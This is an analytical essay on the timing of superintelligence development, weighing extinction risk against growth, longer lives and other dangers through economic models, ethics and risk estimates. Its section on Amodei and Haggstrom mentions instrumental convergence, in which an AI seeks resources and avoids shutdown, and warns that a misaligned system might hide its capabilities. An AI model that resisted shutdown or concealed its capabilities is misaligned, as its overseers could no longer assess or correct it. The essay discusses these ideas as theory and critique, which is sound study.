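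Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and speed doesn't affect the cumulative hazard. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the cumulative hazard doubles. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the cumulative hazard by about 29%. If all the risk comes from making progress, the safest choice is to stop altogether.

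Good safety policy can make speed less dangerous if one precaution covers several experiments at once. For example, a city that monitors its wastewater for new diseases watches for leaks from every laboratory in the area. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore consider the effect of speed on step risk ambiguous.

In a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive" and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, the safest rate is always above zero if existing technology poses any risk. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that the safest rate is higher than today's. Technology could still grow in a world that slowed AI considerably.

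Some advocates of speed draw much stronger conclusions. 2PM recommends outrunning risk instead of waiting, and *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, suggests that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

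### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the economic growth AI could bring against its danger. He supposes that using advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. People decide how long to use it and then stop, keeping the living standards they have reached.

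Whether another year of AI is worthwhile depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Another year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing everything and increases consumption by 10%, so it is worthwhile until the ratio reaches 10 (10%/1%). The ratio rises as people get richer, and it rises much faster if γ is high.

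| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio is already too high, and people should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures, so the table shows only how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk. It also implies that people will disagree, because poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do and may reasonably accept more risk to get it.

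In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest one-time extinction risk they should accept, including in a case where AI immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considers a case where AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
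|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate, the future is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate to 0.5% raises that to 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67 years. This gain alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, and higher consumption raises the acceptable risk further.

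Bostrom's results depend on the same consideration, though Jones's figures are lower. If the death rate fell to Bostrom's one in 1,400, longer life alone would justify a risk of about 46% on Jones's assumptions, compared with 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. Most of the difference comes from discounting. When Jones gives distant years almost as much weight as present ones, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate. If AI does not halve the death rate, the acceptable risk falls to about 3% or less for γ of 2 or 3.

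These limits apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research reduces the risk. A forum post extending his model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of a pause. A correction to the post's code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in some cases.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also supports the conclusion about consumption. In that paper, extinction risk grows with consumption. If γ is above 1, people should accept very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

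This makes it difficult to use both arguments for speed. Growth leads to safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model only if γ is above 1, but the higher γ is, the less extinction risk extra wealth can justify. If γ is 2, prosperity is not a good enough reason to accept a large risk from AI, so anyone who wants to accept one has to appeal to longer lives or to protection from other dangers.

Jones has since studied how much people should pay to make AI safer. In a draft, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he observes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend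 to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. In 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment received about $100 million a year. Jones's result depends on whether extra spending would reduce the risk, but the gap is so large that even a much less optimistic estimate would justify spending more.

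### Changing the order instead of the speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of diseases may well do more good than changing the pace of all research. This approach is called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

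Bostrom thought nobody could completely prevent the development of a commercially valuable technology, but people might influence when it arrived. For example, they could develop vaccines, sensors and protective equipment early and delay biological weapons as long as possible. He counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because he thought it could reduce overall risk, an argument he repeated in 2003. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today.

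In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg looks at past attempts to stop technologies and argues that bans can work if the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can impose and enforce the ban. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in them seems to have stayed low. Bans on recreational drugs have largely failed because many people want the drugs and small groups can make them in secret. Advanced AI still needs large data centres, but a great many people want it, and no single authority controls it.

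Sandberg therefore focuses more on speeding up protective technologies. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as electronic locks do by preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Others, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the source of the danger. A third kind safely replaces a harmful technology while providing the same benefit. Solar power can replace fossil fuels, for example, and the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled.

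Protective technology also needs less agreement than a ban. If a technology is dangerous enough, one reckless developer can cause a disaster, so a ban has to hold everyone back. But one willing funder may be enough to develop a vaccine, even if all the others think it is a waste of money. People still have to use the technology, though, and Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, was slow to install them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

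In *Preparing for Launch* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP) applies the idea to AI. AI improves faster in some fields than in others, so IFP wants governments to fund defences where progress is likely to be quick. The essay introduces projects for the following five years, including a large-scale effort to fix weaknesses in widely used software and a system for detecting new diseases from genetic material.

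The right approach depends on the field. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same AI as an attacker to find weaknesses and can often fix them quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough. In biology, an engineered virus could spread faster than a government could distribute vaccines or install equipment that disinfects the air. IFP therefore also wants to restrict access to some dangerous capabilities, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies check their customers and the sequences they order.

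IFP adds that differential technological development, as Bostrom first described it, gives too little weight to ordinary benefits. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. These benefits are a good reason to speed up medical AI, but they are a reason to speed up superintelligence only if medical progress requires it.

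#### When protection and danger overlap

Nielsen mainly objects that people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. President Reagan's proposed missile shield would have defended Americans against Soviet missiles, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack first, and its rival may panic before the shield is ready. Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, and many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who can protect his own side before releasing a disease.

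The difficulty is greater for AI, because one system can have thousands of uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Sandberg accepts that his approach works best for technologies with direct, predictable effects and less well for general-purpose ones. Nielsen does not reject the idea, but wants independent groups to keep checking whether supposedly protective projects reduce risk.

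The approach is more convincing for particular applications than for AI as a whole. Early detection of diseases is useful whether superintelligence arrives in three years or thirty. Superintelligence itself could count as the most protective technology or the most dangerous one, so the approach cannot be used to decide whether to hurry towards it. Sandberg concludes that methods for making AI safe should arrive before powerful AI, which could mean speeding up work on the methods, slowing down AI development, or both.

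### Amodei's case for continuing

Amodei defended continued AI development in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects AI companies to create a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" soon, and in a 2024 essay he predicted that such systems could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. The 2026 essay is about the dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse, the concentration of power and job losses. Amodei discusses ways to reduce these dangers, but according to the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, he insists that developers must keep advancing AI's capabilities.

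Amodei argues in part that the most pessimistic predictions rest on weak theory. Many start from instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help it achieve that goal. He replies that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. In his experience, AI behaviour is messy and hard to predict from first principles.

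Haggstrom agrees that instrumental convergence does not make disaster inevitable, but objects that Amodei appeals to his experience without explaining what he has learned from it. If laboratory work shows that the theory fails in ways that benefit people, Amodei should say how. Unpredictability is also a poor argument for continuing, because if nobody can reliably predict how a more capable system will behave, developers cannot be confident that it will be safe.

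Haggstrom also criticises Amodei's podcast remark that everyone in the room would know if a country of geniuses existed, because a misaligned system might hide how capable it was. Research by Anthropic and others suggests that AI systems are beginning to understand their own situation well enough to make this a real concern. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he fears Amodei would go ahead without it.

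Amodei's position on speed has changed since the essay, as his call for a slowdown in September 2026 shows.

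## Whose interests count: people now alive or all future generations

The rapid scientific progress that Amodei hopes for would help people now alive, many of whom will otherwise die of diseases that have no cure yet. Extinction would kill the same people, but it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed them. How long people should wait for a safer launch depends heavily on whether the loss of those generations counts.

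In his 2026 models, Bostrom counts only people now alive. In a 2003 paper, he took the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. That same year, he also argued for building superintelligence early.

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the unused energy that stars give off. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and supposes that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each, or 10<sup>23</sup> people at any one time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run human minds, the loss is about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives a second.

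Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the resources remain usable for a billion years, a one-year delay would waste a billionth of them, while extinction would waste them all. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in 100 million.

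On the view that all future generations count, it hardly matters that a pause in AI development would postpone future lives. The serious risk in waiting is that some other catastrophe might happen in the meantime.

Bostrom addresses the argument to utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, but it also works for people who value friendship, character or beauty, provided they think such goods add up across lives and count about as much later as now. As the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, later writers often use that phrase for the loss of the whole future through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.

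Thorstad, who also criticised Aschenbrenner's growth model, has challenged the huge value that this reasoning gives to reducing risk. *Summary* explains that high risks in later centuries make surviving this one less valuable, because humanity would probably not last long afterwards. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect another 1,000 years, and one percentage point of risk reduction would be worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million. The value is overwhelming only if people can eliminate most later risks. A successful superintelligence is supposed to do that, so the challenge weakens the case for launching one safely less than it weakens the case for other ways of reducing risk.

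Bostrom also considered utilitarians who take the person-affecting view. They mostly leave future generations out of their calculation, because any large decision changes who has children and when, and therefore which people will exist. Someone born in 2150 after a long pause would probably not have existed without it, so the pause did not make that person better or worse off.

If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, extinction would deprive each existing person of about 40 years of life. Bostrom compared that loss to disasters such as world poverty and disease, which are terrible but do not outweigh everything else. However, he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that a breakthrough would let some of them live long enough to benefit below about 1%. They might then gain an enormous amount, but only if they survived both old age and the arrival of dangerous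 technology. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against safety, whereas an impersonal one should always choose safety. He quantified that trade-off in 2026.

### How far apart the answers are

Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder that does the same calculation for humanity as a whole. Binder assumes that people can build a superintelligence whenever they like, and that humanity achieves its full potential if the superintelligence is aligned and dies out otherwise. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

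Let δ be the yearly rate of extinction from other causes, *p*<sub>0</sub> the risk of launching today and *r* the continuous rate of safety progress, as before. If people wait *t* years, humanity must first survive the wait and then the launch. The chance that it survives both is

W(*t*) = e<sup>−δ*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>).

Let *p* be the launch risk at some moment during the wait. Waiting slightly longer lowers that risk at the rate *rp*. It also exposes humanity to other causes of extinction at the rate δ, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is δ(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

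*p*<sup>∗</sup> = δ/(δ + *r*).

This is the highest launch risk worth taking. If today's risk is higher, the best wait is (1/*r*) ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*<sup>∗</sup>).

With an extinction rate of 0.1% a year and safety improving by 10% a year, this gives the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier, compared with about 19% in Bostrom's basic model.

| What counts as the cost of waiting | Yearly hazard | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
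|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| Extinction only | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| Extinction only | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| Every death | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |

The gap comes almost entirely from the hazard. If δ is 2.5%, Binder's formula also gives about 19%. Bostrom's result is very slightly lower because people in his model can still die after a successful launch. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly it is becoming safer, but disagree by decades about when to launch it, if one compares the launch with a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity ends and the other with a 2.5% yearly chance that any given person dies.

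The launch date chosen on one view does worse on the other. If the starting risk is 50%, launching after 9.4 years gives humanity an 81% chance of surviving, compared with 95% after 38 years. But a person alive today has a 64% chance of living through a successful launch after 9.4 years, and only a 39% chance after 38.

The figure of 2.5% is also too high for the next decade or two. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. His model spreads deaths evenly, but the world's population is young, so most of its deaths are still decades away. At a constant 0.8% a year, the best wait for people starting from a 50% risk would be about 19 years instead of 9.4, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 7%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait for them is probably somewhere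 in between.

Governments and companies may have reasons of their own to launch early. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, perhaps because it fears a nuclear war, might accept a launch risk of almost 9%. Binder points out that safety research could then backfire. If a new technique lowers the launch risk from 12% to 8%, a government that would have held back may now launch, even if a more patient project would otherwise have waited until the risk fell to 1%.

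### Objections to judging by life expectancy

In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader of the LessWrong version of his paper based an objection on this. Suppose one launch would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, while a second would have a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live that long. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, so the simplest model treats the two launches alike. Most people would find the first horrifying, but the second looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the roughly 240 million survivors of the first could have descendants.

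Bostrom replied that the simplest model ignores how benefits are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the average results are the same. A lottery would give everyone equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, and some people object to that inequality in itself.

The reader accepted the point about inequality but thought the objection also applied to the later models. For example, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly safety progress, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. That is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live much longer.

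Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress helps him less than it might seem, because launching a superintelligence is also an act. The two cases do differ in inequality, but if that difference makes the gamble preferable, then it is better for everyone to die than for some to survive, which few egalitarians would accept. The comparison shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide to whether people should take such a risk, though not that they should never take one.

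#### What existing people want for the future

Another objection is that existing people want their children to do well and humanity to continue, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. An analysis that included those wishes would give future generations some weight within the person-affecting view.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he left for later work. This is a large omission because, unlike concern for living relatives, the wish has no opposing consideration to offset it.

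People disagree about how strong the wish is. One LessWrong critic pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and thought almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on such projects and often leave future generations with large debts. He thought governments came closer to benefiting existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally.

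People can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still not be indifferent to extinction. A defender of Bostrom's approach cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked a simple question about human extinction did not consider it uniquely bad. These findings are evidence against the idea that most people share the values of *Astronomical Waste*, but not evidence that they care only about people now alive.

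The same critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. In Bostrom's models, a slim hope does not justify the gamble, and people take it only once. But if four generations in a row each accepted a 19% risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would more likely than not die out. The person-affecting view gives each generation reason to care about this cumulative risk only insofar as it affects that generation's own members.

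### Consent

Even if an early launch would benefit the average person, that would not necessarily give anyone the right to impose the risk. Haggstrom (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Haggstrom acknowledges that AI could bring much larger benefits, but the companies are also risking the lives of everyone on Earth and, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody.

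In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse a treatment. Haggstrom does not think this rule can apply to technology that affects everyone, because a single objector could then stop any large project. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says nothing like this exists now.

A reader on LessWrong made a similar complaint, that the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison had no say. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but that someone could still analyse the options to help the patient choose. He also expected processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate to decide the outcome anyway, so he thought it useful to know which way to nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it does not give a company permission to act on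 the result. The comparison is also limited because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, not everyone's.

Haggstrom anticipates the reply that people would consent if they understood their own interests. He considers this paternalism. He accepts some kinds of paternalism, but not the kind that would accept a very high chance of killing everyone for the sake of radically longer lives.

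Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people impose small risks of death on others all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. The argument therefore has to be about how large the risk from AI is, not just whether AI might kill people. Haggstrom agrees that some level of AI risk would be too small to worry about, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, but he judges the present risk to be well above 10%. Traffic is also a poor comparison at that level of risk, because drivers follow rules that voters can change and no driver can kill everyone.

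The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept from AI development. He would accept 2%, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Haggstrom does not give his own figure, but he warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

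### The harm done by delay

One LessWrong reader, who gives existing people even more priority than Bostrom does in the paper, argued that pausing AI development would gravely harm billions of them, including the parents and relatives of those who call for a pause, by delaying medical progress. If 62 million people die each year, a ten-year pause that delayed effective treatments by ten years would lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths.

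The same reader objected to the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*. If each of 10<sup>23</sup> possible people counts as much as a living person, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. He thought no acceptable moral theory could treat living people that way, even if AI were riskier than he believed. But he admitted that his case for developing AI quickly depended largely on the risk being low.

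Another reader replied that failing to save people is different from harming them. The reader argued that you could sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure. The defender of speed answered that a government that forced companies to stop would be more like someone who held a surgeon at gunpoint while the patient died.

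The deaths during a delay count against it whichever comparison is better. The difference between the comparisons matters only to people who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and it does little to support faster development. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone clearly causes harm, whereas a pause leaves people to die of diseases they already face.

Concern for living people isn't always a reason to move quickly. Extinction would kill them too, and a rapid transition could take their jobs or concentrate power in a few hands. Haggstrom now considers arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years. He can object to that risk without assuming anything about how much people who might exist in the future matter.

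### Views that combine both concerns

Many people would give some weight to humanity's survival and some to their own. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that mixed views could support either conclusion, depending on what they added. On LessWrong he suggested that the person-affecting view might be a "caucus" in a moral parliament. Such a parliament is a way of handling uncertainty about ethics, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates negotiate over what to do.

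The method of combining the views makes a large difference. Suppose someone gives the impersonal view a 1% chance of being right and multiplies that chance by the number of future lives at stake. The numbers in *Astronomical Waste* are so large that the impersonal view would still determine the conclusion. If the views were instead represented in a parliament in proportion to their probability, the impersonal view would have 1% of the delegates, who could not dictate policy to the rest.

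A third method is to decide how much humanity's survival is worth compared with one's own life. The table extends Bostrom's basic model with a fixed bonus for humanity surviving both the wait and the launch. The launch risk starts at 50%, safety improves by 10% a year, and the yearly hazards are 2.5% for individuals and 0.1% for humanity.

| Value of humanity's survival, compared with one's own 1,400 years | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that a person now alive lives through a successful launch |
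|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 64% |
| A tenth | 10 years | 17% | 82% | 64% |
| The same | 16 years | 9% | 90% | 61% |
| Ten times as much | 31 years | 2% | 95% | 45% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 38 years | 1% | 95% | 39% |

A moderate compromise requires fairly small sacrifices from both sides. Waiting 16 years instead of 9.4 halves the risk at launch and lowers the chance that people now alive will live through a successful launch by only about three percentage points. The last seven years of the longest wait add almost nothing to humanity's prospects but lower existing people's chance by another six points.

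People would wait much longer if they gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations, the compromise considered earlier, than if they valued humanity's survival at a tenth of their own long life. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so people can delay for a long time before losing a tenth of it. Starting from a 50% risk, people who made that sacrifice would wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

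Delegates in a moral parliament could also agree to speed up work on ageing while holding back the most dangerous AI systems, provided that specialised AI and human researchers could make enough progress without those systems. Delegates who care about living people want cures more than they want superintelligence itself, and those who care about future generations have no reason to oppose most medical research.

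### What risks people say they would accept

Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. No survey in this debate has asked them that, but a survey of 933 Australians, introduced in the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), asked about a smaller benefit. Half of them would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change, according to Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%.

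Noetel also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the delay is also the better choice in Binder's model, because it removes 4.5 percentage points of risk and adds only about one, from ten years of background risk at 0.1% a year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, launching immediately is better, because the average person he assumes would have a 22% chance of dying during those ten years.

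A majority supported delays of up to 50 years. That is more cautious than either model if the delay brings the same reduction in risk, since 50 years at 0.1% a year would add almost five percentage points of background risk. Those respondents may think the other dangers are smaller or dislike advanced AI for other reasons.

The results are some evidence that Bostrom's models do not describe what people want, but they come from a single survey in one rich country. Australians live long, comfortable lives by world standards, which gives them more reason to wait. "Catastrophe" can also mean something less than extinction. People's answers may also depend on whether the question reminds them how many will die during the delay.

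Bostrom notes that what people say they want may differ from what would benefit them. They may have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, misjudge their own interests, or give answers that sound respectable. But he also lists concern for grandchildren and future generations among the reasons, and a cautious answer based on that concern is not a mistake.

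## How large the other risks are, and what AI does to them

The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on what else could kill people in the meantime. Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on these other dangers being large, since escaping them is supposed to justify the risk of building superintelligence. Natural disasters are far too unlikely to justify that risk. Human-made risks are larger, but estimates vary widely, and existing AI is already changing some of these risks.

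### Natural risks

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humanity has survived to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes has always been μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>. A high μ would make our survival very unlikely, so they ruled out high values. The method covers all natural dangers together, including any that nobody has identified.

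| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the highest risk allowed | Highest yearly risk allowed | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower. The last row assumes that earlier human species faced dangers similar to ours.

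The record might be misleading because only a species that survives long enough to do science can examine its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this problem in several ways, and found that correcting for it raises the limits by less than a factor of two if the ability to do science arises by chance in a single step. In a very dangerous world, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would mostly have developed it early, so their histories would be short. Our long history would tell us little only if science always took close to 200,000 years to develop. The researchers consider this implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some chance.

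The limits do not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which our ancestors did not face. A natural disease that spreads faster because of air travel is a borderline case.

### Toby Ord's estimates

The risks people create have no comparable record, so estimates of them rest on judgement. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Most of the table's figures come from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, and the rest come from the summary of an interview with Ord by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020).

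| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the estimates for engineered pandemics and AI, the two largest in the table, need reassessing.

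If the AI risk is independent of the others, Ord's total implies a risk of about 7% from everything else, or 0.08% a year, which is close to the 0.1% used in the examples. Engineered pandemics account for nearly half of the 7%. Most of the rest comes from dangers not listed in the table, including some that nobody has foreseen. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters contribute very little.

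*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's figures to work out whether a year's delay is worthwhile. It starts from the guesses that launching superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Delay then reduces total risk unless other dangers add more than about 1% a year. Natural risks add only 0.0001% a year, and Ord's total for all risks except AI is about a twelfth of that 1% threshold.

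A constant yearly rate can hide the danger from technologies that have not arrived yet, such as advanced synthetic biology. If most of Ord's 1-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics fell within one decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 0.3%, ten times the average over the century.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to get better estimates. It brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers put them in teams and offered prizes, hoping that discussion would lead them to agree, but it didn't.

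*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' figure was about twice as high for catastrophe and six times as high for extinction. Experts seem to have thought a catastrophe was much more likely to lead to extinction than superforecasters did, since their extinction figure is 30% of their catastrophe figure, compared with 11% for superforecasters.

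Extinction is harder to bring about than catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a disaster would have to kill almost everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to either fail to learn about the threat or fail to respond in time.

Neither group is obviously more trustworthy. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years, and nobody can check their record on extinction. Experts know more about the dangers, but people who worry about a danger may be more likely to study it. The tournament also ended in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so the forecasters had not seen what recent AI systems can do.

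### How much the disagreement matters

The tournament's extinction figures include AI, so they give an upper limit on the risk from everything else. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, that limit is 0.08% a year for the experts and 0.013% for the superforecasters. The table shows the results of using these figures and Ord's in Binder's model, in which people care only about humanity's survival. The launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

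| Source of the estimate | Yearly risk from everything except AI | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, natural risks only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 103 years |
| Superforecasters | at most 0.013% | at most 0.12% | at least 57 years |
| Experts | at most 0.08% | at most 0.7% | at least 40 years |
| Ord, everything except AI | 0.08% | 0.7% | 40 years |

None of these estimates supports a launch in the next few years if the starting risk is 50%. The length of the wait is also not very sensitive to them. In this model, dividing the background risk by ten adds about 22 years to the wait, however small the risk already is. Launching immediately at a 50% risk would be justified only if the other dangers threatened extinction at a rate above 10% a year.

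The starting risk from AI matters too. Someone who accepted Ord's figures but thought superintelligence was already 99.5% safe should launch it now, since the 0.5% risk would be below the 0.7% limit. People who favour speed on these grounds must therefore believe either that the danger from AI is low or that safety will improve very slowly.

### What an aligned superintelligence could do

The calculation assumes that a successful launch ends all the other risks. This is more plausible for some risks than others, because many of the best protections depend on people's cooperation as well as better technology.

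| Danger | How a superintelligence might help | What people would still have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Find asteroids earlier and deflect them, produce food without sunlight, build settlements beyond Earth | The cost, and rules for who controls the technology |
| Engineered pandemics | Detect outbreaks early, design vaccines and treatments quickly, clean the air in buildings | Checks on laboratories and DNA orders, vaccination, perhaps much more surveillance |
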